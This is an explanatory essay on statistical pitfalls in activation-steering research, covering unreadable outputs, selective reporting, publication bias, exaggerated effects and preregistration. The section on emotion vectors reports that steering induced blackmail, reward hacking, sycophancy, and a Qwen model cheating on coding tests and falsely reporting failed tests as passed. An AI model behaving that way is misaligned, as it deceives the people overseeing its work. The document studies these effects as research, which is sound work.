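The last two columns change the interpretation of model D's result. The average unsteered rating was 50, so 12 unreadable answers with a rating of 0 lower the average by 12 × 50 / 100 = 6 points, which is the entire effect. The other 88 answers didn't change on average, and random vectors did almost as much damage. The vector disrupted the model's writing, with no sign that it made the model pessimistic.

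This also weakens the evidence that optimism steering affects the models differently. If the team counts only readable answers in model D, its effect is 0 with a standard error of about 2.1, and the p-value for a difference among the four models rises from 0.006 to 0.17. The readable answers are a selected group, so this result shouldn't replace the main one, but readers need to see both.

The verdicts in the table are also not corrected for testing four models. If the team singles out model B after seeing the results, Holm's correction raises that model's p-value from 0.016 to 0.066.

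A faithful sentence for the abstract would be:

> Optimism vectors raised the judge's rating by 6 points in model B (95% interval 1 to 11; p = 0.07 after correction for testing four models). In model A, any effect was smaller than 5 points, and in model C the result was inconclusive. In model D, ratings fell by 6 points because 12 of the 100 steered answers were unreadable.

A misleading sentence for the same table would be:

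> Optimism steering is highly model-dependent: it succeeds in model B, has no effect in models A and C, and backfires in model D.

Each part of the misleading version corresponds to something in the table, but it reports C's inconclusive result as a null, implies a difference between B and C that the data don't support, and describes broken outputs as a change in the trait. "Steering had no effect on average across four models" would be just as misleading.

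### Denominators, dropped models and released outputs

Every estimate needs a denominator, preferably the number of prompts the team planned to use. If answers are missing, the table should give the number missing in each condition. Bas and Novak, for instance, treated refusals and answers their judge couldn't score as missing, so their averages describe only the scored answers. If steering toward public figures produced more unusable answers than steering toward personality traits, the averages would cover different shares of the attempts.

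The same rule applies to runs and traits. Bhandari and Wade state that they estimated the downside of lengthening Mistral's reasoning from only three of five runs, because the other two failed a reliability criterion. Zeng and colleagues list 7 steerable, 7 natural and 4 intractable general traits for gpt-oss-20b, which adds up to 18 instead of 19. They explain in a note under the table that the missing trait is "evil", for which the model refused to write the examples needed to build a vector. Their definition of intractable includes such refusals, so the intractable count could reasonably be 5 of 19. Readers can make that correction because the paper discloses the missing trait.

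A paper should also name every model the team tried and explain when and why the team dropped any of them. Bhandari and Wade left Gemma-2-9B out of the sentiment experiment because it needed steering coefficients about ten times as large as the other models did. They disclosed the exclusion, and their reason doesn't depend on how much accuracy Gemma lost. Still, the three remaining models may look more alike than all four would have.

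Dropping a model because of its result is much worse. If the invented team left out model D, the pooled mean would rise from +0.8 to +2.6 points. When the team has a good reason to exclude a model, such as a broken vector, it can report the results with and without that model.

Finally, the team should release its individual outputs, as Singh's reporting standard requires. Each output should have its own row giving the model, prompt, vector, condition, full text of the answer and score. Readers need these rows to run the more precise test of the difference between two models, because standard errors alone don't show how strongly the models' effects are correlated across prompts. Bhandari and Wade had kept the full text, so they could correct their scoring error without running the models again.

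## Why does the published record on steering favour successes?

If the invented team had published only its result for model B, readers would have seen a 6-point gain in optimism but learned nothing about model A, where any effect was too small to matter, or model D, where the vector broke the outputs. Such selective reporting can happen without bad faith. Researchers try several traits and models, tune the layer and strength, print a few striking answers, and write a paper if the numbers look good. Reviewers may then prefer the papers that report a success.

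Steering papers contain direct evidence of selection among traits, models, settings and printed examples. The evidence about which studies get written up and accepted comes from other fields.

### Traits and models

Some researchers disclose that they dropped traits. Ong and colleagues measured side effects only for vectors that reliably changed their target trait, and Chia and colleagues left out traits that barely responded. Both choices suited each study's purpose, but a reader who counts the traits in published results will overestimate how many can be steered.

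The choice of models can also make the published record favour successes. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods that earlier papers had demonstrated on a handful of models. They used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the next-word probabilities at the final layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability has risen. Its developers had reported results only for the Llama 1 family. Da Silva and colleagues ran it on ten models with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 model and from 0.23 to 0.26 in a Pythia model. It stayed the same in five models and fell in three, by 0.02 to 0.05. On a second test of factual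 accuracy, Llama 1 gained 5 percentage points and no other model gained more than 1.

Part of DoLa's original success also came from a scoring error. Its developers had treated raw scores as log-probabilities without normalizing them. After Da Silva and colleagues corrected this, the gain for Llama 1 on another TruthfulQA measure fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A function vector combines the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words. A task vector is a copy of the activations at one layer. Researchers compute both from prompts with examples and insert them while the model processes a prompt without any, which should make it perform the task. Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating words, and compared each model's steered accuracy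 with its unsteered accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the share of model–task combinations that reached various fractions of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

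These figures are biased in the methods' favour, because Da Silva and colleagues chose the best settings using the same scores that they reported. For function vectors in a 32-layer model, they searched about 2,000 combinations of layer, strength and number of heads, with only 50 word pairs per task. Some of the rise from 20% to 52% is therefore probably luck. The same bias makes the failures more convincing, since a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain a failure when none of about 2,000 combinations worked.

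Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural feature that explained which models responded, although task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of the larger models they tested. DoLa worked best in the model family where its developers had introduced it. Developers adapt a method at every step to the model they build it on, which is enough to make the first report unrepresentative, so this result doesn't show that they tried other models and hid the results. The failure rates don't carry over directly to trait vectors, but Tan and colleagues' results on 40 trait datasets give similar reason for caution.

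### Layer and strength

Suppose the invented team tries its optimism vector at eight layers and five strengths, 40 settings in all. None has any effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The team keeps the setting with the highest estimate. The largest of 40 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.16, so the chosen setting will appear to give a gain of about 2.16 × 2 = 4.3 points on average. There is also a 64% chance that at least one setting shows a gain that would be significant if tested alone.

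The inflation is smaller if the settings are correlated. If every pair of settings has correlation ρ, the formula is

expected best result = 2.16 × SE × √(1 − ρ)

Some correlation is nearly inevitable, because the team subtracts the same unsteered ratings in all 40 comparisons. If steered and unsteered ratings are equally noisy and their noise is independent, ρ is 0.5 and the best setting is expected to appear to gain 3.1 points. Neighbouring layers often have similar effects, which raises the correlation further. At ρ = 0.8, the expected apparent gain is 1.9 points.

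The team can remove this inflation, which correcting for 40 tests wouldn't do, by choosing the setting on one set of prompts (the selection data) and measuring its effect on another (the confirmation data). In this example, the winning setting has an expected gain of zero on the confirmation data. The team can use the confirmation data only once, because if it dislikes the result and tries another layer, those prompts become selection data too.

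*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods using ten instructions for each concept, choosing the steering strength on five and scoring it on the other five. This removes the upward bias that comes from choosing and scoring on the same instructions. But five instructions are few for choosing a strength, and a poor choice makes a method look worse than it is. If the selection set is too small, splitting the data can therefore replace a false success with a false null.

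A team with few prompts can choose the steering settings on one half of the prompts and score them on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. If the two halves lead to different settings, the average describes the tuning procedure rather than any single setting.

### Printed examples

A paper has room for only a few examples, and the author usually picks them. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions in Google's Gemma 2 27B. The first figure shows passages where twelve of these vectors were highly active, and Hollowell acknowledges choosing them from the highest-scoring passages partly because they were suitable for printing.

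In the figure, the vectors mostly respond to emotional passages. Across the whole collection of texts, however, at least 52% of the 171 vectors peaked on a token with only a structural role. When a text contained the name of the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Hollowell's counts are useful because readers who saw only the figure could easily form too tidy an impression.

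### What happened to the emotion vectors

Hollowell was repeating part of a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which introduced these vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built each vector from short stories about characters feeling the emotion. Williams (2026) describes their main findings in a philosophical review, *Do bots feel bad?*. The vectors differed most along an axis that matched human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. Steering toward desperation increased blackmail and reward hacking (cheating on a task's tests instead of solving the task), while steering toward "loving" increased sycophancy.

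All of this came from one proprietary model, and Anthropic released neither the code nor the stories, so other researchers had to rebuild the method on open models. Hollowell generated 205,200 new stories, as many as in the original. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used two smaller models and two smaller sets of stories. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, tested reward hacking.

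| Finding in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Result in these open-model studies |
|---|---|
| The first axis matches valence (correlation 0.81) | 0.72 in Gemma 2 27B; at best 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B |
| The second axis matches arousal, or intensity (0.66) | 0.67 in Gemma 2 27B, but unstable; peaks of 0.17 to 0.45 in the smaller models, depending on the stories |
| Steering toward desperation increases reward hacking | Partly retested, in Qwen3.6-27B |
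| Steering toward desperation increases blackmail | Not retested |
| Steering toward "loving" increases sycophancy | Not retested |

The valence result holds up well. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, also found that valence and arousal organize the emotion representations in three open models. But selection affects the comparison with Claude, because 0.76 and 0.83 are the highest correlations across all layers and both sets of stories, while the original figure comes from a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude. With one set of stories, the correlation in Gemma-4-E4B fell to nearly zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the last layers. Luck can't explain a correlation of 0.83 over 171 emotions, but the correlations are as strong as in Claude only at the best layers.

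Hollowell fixed the layer at two-thirds depth to match the original. The arousal correlation was almost identical to Claude's, but Hollowell did not count it as replicated because it appeared only in late layers and with the full set of emotions. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation dropped to 0.43. This also explained why another team, working with 27 emotions, had failed to find a single arousal axis, so the apparent difference between models was mostly due to the number of emotions.

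The causal claims have been tested less. Van der Ben and colleagues left steering to future work, and Hollowell placed it outside the study's scope. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered small open models, and an independent classifier confirmed the intended change of emotion in 37 of 40 scenarios. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports a consistent pattern of steered expressions of pain in all 25 models tested, which is good evidence that some steering effects are widespread. However, both results concern the emotion a model expresses, and a model could write more desperate text without being any more likely to commit blackmail.

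Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues came closest to retesting a claim about misbehaviour. They built a "task badness" vector from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and gave Qwen coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating. On one task, the unsteered model cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the vector at moderate strength cut this to 39%, and subtracting a desperation vector reduced cheating less. On a second task, adding the task-badness vector raised cheating from 41% to 87%. These results partly support the original claim, but they come from two tasks in one model. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, activity along the vector did not distinguish runs in which the model cheated from runs in which it failed honestly.

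At twice the moderate strength, cheating on the first task fell to zero. But the model could no longer recognise failure, and in 13 of 20 runs it kept reporting that failed tests had passed. A search for the lowest cheating rate would have selected this setting, and fresh data would probably have confirmed the zero rate. Fresh data protect against chance results, but a team still needs to check the outputs for damage.

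It is also unclear whether these vectors represent emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the original method can't distinguish an emotion from the kind of situation in which people feel it. The larger effect of task badness fits that view. But when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split their vector, the half related to mood had the strongest effect of all.

### Studies that never appear

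The evidence on unpublished studies comes from other fields. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites work by Franco and colleagues showing that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from social science experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, adds that strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than nulls to be written up, and 40 points more likely to be published. Most of the unpublished null results therefore never reached a reviewer.

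Lee cites a comparison of two kinds of psychology paper to show the combined effect of all these filters. Of 152 standard papers, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports, which a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. Reviewers' preferences can't explain the whole gap, because registered reports also limit researchers' choice of analysis, and some researchers may pick this format for hypotheses they doubt.

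The example closest to steering comes from a review of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

These figures make publication bias in steering research plausible, but none of them measures it. Measuring it directly would require a list of the steering experiments researchers started, including those they abandoned. Da Silva and colleagues complain that much of the interpretability research behind steering appears in blog posts with exciting results and little formal evaluation, but they give no count. Blog posts could also make null results easier to publish.

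Negative results about steering do get published. Wu and colleagues found that prompting outperformed every steering method they tested, and *Steering off Course* appeared in the proceedings of a major conference. But both studies were large, and Wu and colleagues also introduced a new method that did well. A researcher whose one vector failed in one model has a much weaker case for publication, so results of that kind are probably missing most often.

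### Exaggeration and wrong signs

When only significant results get published, the published effects are too large, even if every study is honest and nobody tunes anything. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) illustrates this with a study of women's voting preferences before the 2012 US election. The study reported a difference of 17 percentage points between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle (p = 0.035, which implies a standard error of about 8.1 points). Polls show that few voters change their minds during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points near the upper end of plausible effects.

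With a standard error of 8.1, an estimate must be at least 16 points from zero to be significant. If the true effect is 2 points, the study had 6% power to detect it, and any significant estimate is at least eight times too large in magnitude. Significant results from studies like it would exaggerate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% would have the wrong sign. At 80% power, the average exaggeration factor is only 1.12 and sign errors almost never occur.

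The same calculation for the judge ratings in the invented study gives:

| Prompts | True effect | Power | Average exaggeration if significant | Wrong sign if significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 point | 6% | 9.4 times | 24% |
| 25 | 5 points | 24% | 2.0 times | 0.3% |
| 400 | 1 point | 17% | 2.5 times | 0.9% |
| 400 | 5 points | Above 99% | 1.0 times | About 0% |

The calculation needs a plausible effect size from outside the study, because using the study's own estimate would repeat the mistake of observed power. Published effects are a poor source, since they have often been selected for statistical significance too. Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of values.

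Exaggerated effects can also make later studies fail. Suppose a team with 25 prompts publishes an effect of 10 points when the true effect is 5. A second team plans to replicate the result in another model and uses about 31 prompts, which gives 80% power to detect a 10-point effect. If the true effect in the new model is also 5 points, the replication has less than 30% power. It will most likely get a nonsignificant result, and readers may conclude that the two models differ.

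### Successes that hold up

Raj's study of contrastive activation addition is the best evidence that selection doesn't always inflate results by much. Raj used separate questions to build the vectors, choose the layer and strength, and run the final test (900, 300 and 300 for sycophancy). The search covered every layer, then nine strengths at each of nine layers, so there were many chances for a setting to score well by luck.

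Across 109 operating points, the average gain in the probability of the intended answer was 0.125 on the selection data and 0.124 on the new questions, and the two sets of gains had a rank correlation of 0.945. The best-of-40 example assumed that no setting worked, so the winner's gain was pure noise, whereas Raj's settings had real effects. Those effects were large compared with the noise, since an operating point's gain typically changed by only about 0.02 between the two datasets.

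The capability results were less stable. Of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, only 24 had a usable strength on the selection data when the permitted capability loss was 1 percentage point. On new questions, 23 of the 24 kept their behavioural gain, but only 9 (37.5%) also stayed within the limit. That share was 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and rose only to 76.8% with a limit of 5.

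Selection probably contributed to these failures. Raj's procedure picks the strength with the largest gain among those that satisfy the limit, which favours strengths that only just satisfy it, sometimes by luck. The 1-point limit is also hard to verify with 1,500 questions per benchmark. If steering did no damage on average but changed whether 5% of the answers were right, the lower end of the confidence interval would typically be close to −1 point. Raj acknowledges that some of the failures may reflect this uncertainty instead of real damage.

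The gains also carried over less well to different kinds of test. A judge rated free-text answers from 0 to 4 for the targeted behaviour. For sycophancy, the average moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, it rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with both negative and positive steering. Accuracy on maths problems, which Raj had not used to limit the steering strength, fell by an average of 10 points, although the estimate for any one operating point is rough because the test had only 64 problems. A paper that reported only the benchmarks used to limit the steering strength would have made the vectors look safer than they were.

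One convincing case is enough to show that a direction in activation space can control a model's choices. The swing from 0.01 to 0.99 that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma shows this, even though Qwen responded weakly. Selecting successes becomes a problem when someone treats such a case as typical, or when the success is small enough that it could be due to luck across many attempts.

There is also a good reason to publish fewer nulls than successes. Many nulls come from poor implementation, whereas a large effect that beats good controls is hard to produce by accident. Even minor technical choices can affect the results. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) points out that Jeong's comparison of two ways to extract emotion vectors may have confounded the effect of the method with that of numerical precision.

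Lee proposes sorting unpublished failures into flawed studies, sound studies that found nothing, and ambiguous cases. Many failed steering experiments are probably ambiguous, because researchers tend to abandon a vector that shows no effect before running a positive control or a full dose-response curve.

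## What should be fixed before the steered outputs are seen?

A team can prevent much of this selection by writing down its plan before seeing any steered outputs. In a preregistered study, the researchers deposit a dated copy of their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses in advance. A result is confirmatory if the plan specified the test, and exploratory if the researchers devised or changed the test after seeing data. One paper can contain both kinds. An exploratory finding may well be true, but its p-value is hard to interpret.

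Registered reports also help reduce the number of null results that go unpublished. Researchers send their plan to a journal, reviewers ask for changes, and the journal agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan or justify any departure. With ordinary preregistration, a team can still abandon a disappointing study without telling anyone.

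### The debate in language research

In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argued for preregistration and found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned it. They drafted questions for researchers to answer before starting different kinds of study. For a reproduction, researchers would state what counts as success and what margin of error they allow. They argued most strongly for registered reports, partly because reviewers can correct a flawed design before anyone runs the experiment.

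Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux replied in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) with a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic points out that researchers can explore first and then register only what worked. Public predictions might also make researchers more attached to their ideas, and students might avoid exploratory work if registered studies carry more prestige.

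The sceptic also argues that negative results should have to meet a higher standard of evidence, because one good setting is enough to show that a technique can help, but showing that it never helps would require testing every setting. This objection is fair against a broad claim like "model A can't be steered toward optimism", but much weaker against a bounded claim, such as that one vector at one operating point changes ratings by less than 5 points.

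Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only for confirmatory work where a false positive could do serious harm, as in medicine or law. They reason that other language experiments take few resources to repeat, so other researchers quickly correct the mistakes. Mistaken null results seem less likely to be corrected quickly, since few people will spend time on a steering vector that reportedly does nothing.

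*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI venues don't require preregistration, and *TypedCSIP* (2026) still describes it as uncommon in language research. Linguistics and software engineering have gone further. Coretta's *New Journal* (2026) announced a linguistics journal devoted to registered reports, and MSR 2027's *Call for Registered Reports* describes a two-stage track at a software engineering conference. Reviewers for that track check confirmatory plans for positive controls, and exploratory studies are also accepted. Machine learning has done more to support replication than preregistration. Replication became an official conference track in 2026, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*.

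### A plan for one test

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template covering exact model versions, verbatim prompts, sampling settings, judges, exclusions and the history of pilot runs. In a steering study, researchers must also fix how they build the vector and choose the operating point.

The table gives an example for one combination in the invented study: model C, optimism, activation addition and the judge's rating. The earlier result was inconclusive, so the team plans a new test on fresh prompts.

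| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Data already seen | 64 prompts, with an effect of +3.0 (−1.9 to +7.9); 40 settings tried on 100 selection prompts |
| Model | Exact checkpoint of model C, numerical precision and chat template |
| Vector | Average difference over 300 listed pairs of examples; adding it should increase optimism |
| Operating point | Layer 14, strength 4, the best of the 40 settings on the selection prompts |
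| Items | 400 listed prompts that nobody has run; one steered and one unsteered answer each, at temperature 0.7 |
| Judge and parser | Archived judge version, rating instructions and code |
| Primary outcome | Average paired difference in the rating |
| Margin | ±5 points, a quarter of what a direct request for optimism adds |
| Family of tests | This test only; all other results are exploratory |
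| Exclusions | None; unreadable answers get a rating of 0 |
| Checks | A prompt for mild optimism raises the rating (95% interval above zero); at most 8 steered answers are unreadable |
| Random control | 20 vectors of matched strength, reported next to the result |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 400 prompts, with no look at the ratings before then |

The team also writes the sentence for each verdict in advance:

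| 95% interval | Sentence in the paper |
|---|---|
| Wholly above zero and reaching past +5 | This vector raised optimism ratings in model C. |
| Wholly below zero and reaching past −5 | This vector lowered optimism ratings in model C. |
| Wholly between −5 and +5 | Any effect of this vector on optimism ratings in model C was smaller than 5 points. |
| Includes zero and reaches past −5 or +5 | The test was inconclusive. |
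| Any interval, if a check fails | The study could not test this vector's effect on optimism. |

With a standard deviation of 20 points, 400 prompts give an interval about 3.9 points wide. An interval that narrow can't contain both zero and values above 5, so the result can be inconclusive only if the standard deviation is above about 25. The limit of 8 unreadable answers keeps broken outputs from changing the result much, because eight zeros lower an average rating near 50 by only 1 point.

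Writing the sentence for a failed check in advance matters because researchers may otherwise present a broken test as a null result. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of studies of a specialised language model, registered "premise not met" as a possible result. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) fixed its decision margin and control thresholds before the vectors existed, and declared in advance that a null would be the more publishable outcome. Luo and colleagues also fixed SteerCheck's criteria in advance.

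The analysis code belongs in the plan too, including its random seeds. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which was not preregistered, reports that one adjusted p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim runs although the data behind it hadn't changed. All the comparisons shared one stream of random numbers, so adding a model changed the draws for the other models. The final analysis gives each comparison its own seed.

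### Predictions for five models

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) report a preregistered steering study with a mixed result. They studied calculations in which a model's only mistake is one wrong plus or minus sign. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83. The two tasks were 4×4 determinants and integration by parts, a calculus method that adds a minus sign each time it is used.

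Agarwal and colleagues replayed each solution up to the sign and measured how strongly each layer favoured the sign the model went on to write. In every model, this preference usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. Researchers often assume that if they know where a model makes a decision, they can change it there. To test this, the team subtracted a "sign direction" from the activations at two late layers, which should turn a minus into a plus.

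They used 1,000 discovery cases to choose the layers, the direction and the pass marks, and kept 2,253 cases for the test. Before running each model on the held-out cases, they committed its plan to git, which records successive versions of files. Each plan contained six predictions. Broadly, these were that the sign is determined late, the named layers push toward it, the direction separates plus from minus, removing the direction weakens the written sign, the signal also affects correct answers in a specified way, and steering flips signs while a random direction doesn't. For Phi-4, they predicted that the interventions would do almost nothing.

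The last two columns of the table show how many wrongly written minus signs flipped at the highest strength in the held-out cases.

| Model | Predictions passed | Determinant errors decided late | Flipped, determinants | Flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 of 5 | 72% | 17 of 41 | 15 of 28 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5 of 6 | 95% | 39 of 114 | 39 of 56 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6 of 6 | 97% | 5 of 122 | 3 of 68 |
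| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 of 6 | 94% | 42 of 121 | 13 of 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5 of 6 | 80% | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

Of the 29 predictions, 23 passed, five narrowly missed and one clearly missed. Agarwal and colleagues had withdrawn one pass mark for Gemma before measuring anything. Across both batches of data, a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs. In Llama, the real direction also turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs on determinants into plus signs, which shows that it represents "minus" rather than "mistake".

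Steering rarely flipped Phi-4's sign, although its decision was at least as well located as any other model's. The registered claim was that at most 10% of determinant errors would flip, counting both plus and minus signs, and 6 of 145 (4.1%) did. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 9%, so the data support the claim even at the upper end. The intervention cut the written sign's lead over the other sign by an average of 8 logits (the raw scores behind the model's probabilities), so weak steering doesn't fully explain the low flip rate. The median lead was 17.8 logits, too large for a cut of that size to reverse.

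The null therefore applies to the registered strength. In exploratory tests with a strength calibrated for each case, about half of Phi's signs flipped. The team also set the pass marks after seeing discovery data, which made the prediction less risky. The held-out result shows that Phi's resistance extends to new problems, but not that anyone could have predicted the resistance from the circuit's location.

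The score of 23 out of 29 depends on how strict the pass marks were. For Llama and Qwen, the steering prediction required a shift in the right direction and a flat control, but no minimum number of flips. Llama's prediction was also labelled exploratory, and without it the score is 22 out of 28. Phi scored 92.2% on integration, below the 95% mark, but passed the prediction about late decisions because its plan pooled the two tasks. Mistral also missed its mark on integration, and its result was counted as a near miss.

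The clear miss in Qwen was the sign of the direction. The plan predicted that cases with a written minus would score lower along the direction than cases with a plus, but the order was reversed at both registered layers. Agarwal and colleagues call this a reversal of the sign convention. Mistral's plan had used the opposite convention from the start. A steering team can avoid this error by recording which way its vector should push and checking that direction on the selection data.

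Gemma's four near misses came from scoring the registered layers even though another pair later looked better. However, the paper is inconsistent about which layers were registered. The scorecard gives layers 55 and 58, while the description of the steering test gives 58 and 60, and both report the same total of 18 flips. Readers can look for the answer in the frozen files in a public repository.

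### Matching rules to verdicts

A plan is also of little use unless someone checks that the analysis followed it. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tests whether a steering strength chosen in ordinary chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent, using tools over several steps. An automated AI research loop wrote the plans, ran the experiments and scored the outcomes, so Pinto wanted checks that didn't rely on anyone's memory and built a ledger that links each registered rule to the verdict the analysis code produced.

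Pinto searched the code for every verdict that the 299 registered rules could give. For two rules in a finished study, the code couldn't produce any of the possible verdicts. Pinto then wrote the missing analyses, and both predictions held, but Pinto does not count them as blind tests because the data were already known. Another eight verdicts had no code for reasons Pinto lists individually, such as three that belonged to an experiment that never started.

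A prediction can't fail if the code has no way to report failure. The invented team can run its analysis on five made-up datasets, one for each sentence in its plan, to check that the code can report failure.

Pinto's search is limited because finding a verdict's name in the code doesn't prove that the program can reach that line. An early version of the search was so lenient that it found no problems. To enter the study, a model had to show a 25-point change and also beat random vectors, but a separate audit found that the code had tested only the change.

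The ledger also records a failed prediction. Pinto had a formula that correctly ranked the first five models by how much their steering curves shifted between chat and agent settings. For a new model, Gemma-3-12B, the formula predicted the largest normalised shift of the six, with the agent setting needing a higher strength than chat. But the agent reached half the full effect at 62% of the chat strength. Without the registration, Pinto could easily have adjusted the formula and presented all six models as support for it.

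### Recording deviations

Few studies go exactly to plan. For each deviation, the team should give the date, the reason and whether anyone had seen results that could have influenced the change. If the original analysis is still possible, the paper should report it alongside the new one. An entry for model C might read:

> On 3 March, the provider withdrew the registered judge, so we switched to its next version for all ratings. Nobody had yet seen a rating from the 400 test prompts.

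Some deviations are harmless. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) left out a registered step that resampled the data within each type of task. With that step restored, all ten main contrasts stayed above zero and the width of their intervals barely changed.

Some changes to a registered plan affect the conclusion. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of harmful omissions in medical answers, planned to exclude empty outputs but scored them as harmful. It also reports the registered analysis, in which five of six models met the criterion and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). Steering teams likewise have to choose whether to exclude unreadable answers or score them.

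*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a study of models whose refusals had been removed, changed its cutoff for a low-confidence decision from 0.45 to 0.60 after the data had been seen. It reported the original prediction as not confirmed and the new analysis as exploratory. At the new cutoff, the effect in Gemma went against the prediction.

Pinto's main finding is that the strength needed can shift in either direction between chat and agents, but Llama-3.1-8B was the only model that needed a higher strength as an agent. The estimated increase was 1.01, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.27. Two of Pinto's plans had called for excluding strengths above a validity limit. Under that rule, the estimate is 1.35, with an interval from −0.03 to 1.59, which includes zero. Pinto reports both estimates, and together they make an increase likely but unsettled.

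A deviation can also change what kind of claim the data support, which is why Bhandari and Wade called their incomplete pooled result descriptive.

### Private runs and uncertain dates

A steering team can run dozens of private tests and register the one that worked. In Vaccaro's example, 2,430 ways of testing whether language models show anchoring, a bias toward a number they have just seen, gave results ranging from strong anchoring to the reverse. Registration seems more important when experiments are cheap and quick, because private searches are then easier. Vaccaro cites the opposite argument from Horton and colleagues, that registering an experiment has little benefit when running it costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

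A registered experiment with people needs new participants, so a lucky pilot result may not repeat. But a team can rerun a language model on the same prompts, and at a temperature of zero it will give nearly the same answers. Registering a test on those prompts after a successful private run would almost guarantee success. Disclosing the pilot runs helps readers who trust the team, but using fresh prompts in the registered test helps even if the team forgets to mention a run.

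*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of fluid-flow models, kept its later test sets sealed. The code would open them only if the plan was committed and unmodified, and a frozen script opened each set once. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026) checked statistical power without looking at the direction of the effects, then repeated its main test on a new frozen sample of 400 programs. If the claim is meant to cover new models, testing it on a model released after the registration is better still.

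The date of a plan can be uncertain too, because anyone can forge the dates in a git repository, as a contributor to Academia Stack Exchange points out. Many papers also publish a hash, a short code computed from the file, which would change if someone edited the plan. A hash can show that two copies are identical, but not when the plan was written. *What Does a Harness Repair?* gives a hash and a freeze time to the second, but its repository isn't public, so outsiders can't yet check either.

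An outside registry such as the Open Science Framework provides an independent date, and *TypedCSIP* and *IatroBench* both used it. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) relied on GitHub's activity log, which records when the researchers uploaded their files. Neither method can prove that the outputs didn't exist before the recorded date.

Automatic enforcement can also fail unnoticed. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), the researchers wrote a program to enforce their preregistration and later found no evidence that it had ever run.

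### Bad instruments and room for exploration

Committing to a plan in advance does not improve a bad measure. If Bhandari and Wade had kept MMLU as their test of damage, they could have followed their plan perfectly and still missed the damage. A pilot on separate prompts can reveal such problems, and a positive control in the plan can catch those that remain. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a preregistered speech transcription study with a null result, added an audit to confirm that the planned manipulation had taken place. A steering team could do the same by logging the activations before and after it adds the vector.

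Vaccaro also allows plans with several stages, as long as the rules for moving between them are fixed in advance. The invented team might write that if the prompt for mild optimism doesn't raise the ratings in a pilot, the team will switch to a second named judge before testing the vector.

Researchers still need to be able to explore, because they can't predict everything worth testing. Gelman and Loken, who coined the phrase "garden of forking paths" for choices made in response to data, said they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses ahead of time, as quoted by van Miltenburg and colleagues. The explanation for Phi's resistance came partly from exploratory tests. Labelling such results as exploratory takes little effort, and another team can then register them as predictions for new data.

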